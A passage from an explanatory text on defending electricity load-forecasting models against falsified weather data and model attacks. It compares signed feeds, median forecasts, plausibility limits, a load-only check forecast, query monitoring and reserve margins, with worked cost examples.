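| Adversarial training | Helps if the training attacks resemble the transferred ones | Can help | Reduces the worst case |
| Secret parameters | Weakens the attack | Little effect | None, since the attacker has them |
| Randomly switched models | Weakens the attack | Makes answers less consistent | Weakens the attack, less so if the attacker has the whole pool |
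| Query limits and logs | None | Fewer attempts and more traces | None |
| Authenticated feeds | Stop changes in transit | Stop changes in transit | Stop changes in transit, unless an insider has the key |
| Supplier cross-checks and a second forecast | Help if some inputs remain clean | Help if some inputs remain clean | Help if some inputs remain clean |
| Plausibility limits | Remove impossible values | Remove impossible values | Remove impossible values |
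| Reserves | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm | Reduce the harm |

**Authenticated feeds.** A weather supplier can protect its data on the way to the operator by signing each file with a secret key. The operator's software then rejects any file that doesn't match its signature. This works even against an attacker who has the forecasting model, but not against one who has taken over the supplier or tampered with a sensor before the data was signed. Signing data from a few weather suppliers should be cheaper than upgrading thousands of old meters.

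Using the median of several suppliers' temperature forecasts can limit the effect of an attacker who alters only one of them. Suppose three suppliers forecast 41, 42 and 43 degrees. If an attacker raises the highest forecast to 47, the average rises from 42 to 43.3, but the median stays at 42. If the attacker raises the lowest forecast instead, the median can rise only to 43, however large the change. The median may be less accurate than a weighted average on ordinary days, and this defence fails if all three suppliers depend on the same compromised source.

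Plausibility limits catch solar output at night, negative wind speeds and sudden jumps that the weather can't produce. They stop careless attackers, but a careful one can apply the same limits when calculating what changes to make to the data. A change of 2 degrees in a temperature forecast, for example, is usually plausible.

An operator can compare its main forecast with a second one that uses recent load but no weather data. If the two normally agree to within 200 MW, a false temperature that lowers the main forecast by 440 MW should stand out. A second model with a different architecture but the same weather feed would be a weaker check, because the attack may transfer to it and shift both forecasts together. The load-only forecast will be less accurate on average, so it is better used to flag suspicious forecasts than to replace the main one.

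If the operator drops the weather feed after an alarm, the main model has to forecast with missing inputs. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) trains models for this situation. Its algorithm searches for the inputs whose absence would increase the error most, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The method addresses missing data, not false data, so the operator still has to decide which feed to distrust.

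An attacker can get around a limit on the number of requests by spreading queries over several accounts. A forecasting service could instead look for slightly altered copies of the same input window, since a normal customer's window moves forward every hour. The service would have to store the inputs or summaries that preserve similarity, because changing one reading produces a completely different ordinary hash.

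**Reserve capacity** limits the damage when every other defence fails. *Learning-Augmented Power System Operations* (2025) found that when load was uncertain, planning with perfect knowledge of solar output could lead to higher worst-case costs than planning with a forecaster trained to reduce operating costs. Training that forecaster against uncertain load lowered the worst-case cost further. The study didn't include deliberate attacks, but a false load forecast creates a similar gap between planned and actual load.

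In the earlier two-plant example, the actual load was 700 MW and the false forecast was 560 MW. A 3% reserve left plant B off, and the shortage added €985,000 to costs. An 8% reserve would have raised the required capacity to 605 MW, so plant B would have run and nobody would have lost power. But it would also start plant B whenever a 560 MW forecast was correct, adding €13,000 each time. With these invented figures, the larger reserve pays for itself if at least one in 77 of the 560 MW forecasts is 140 MW too low, whether because of an attack or an ordinary error.
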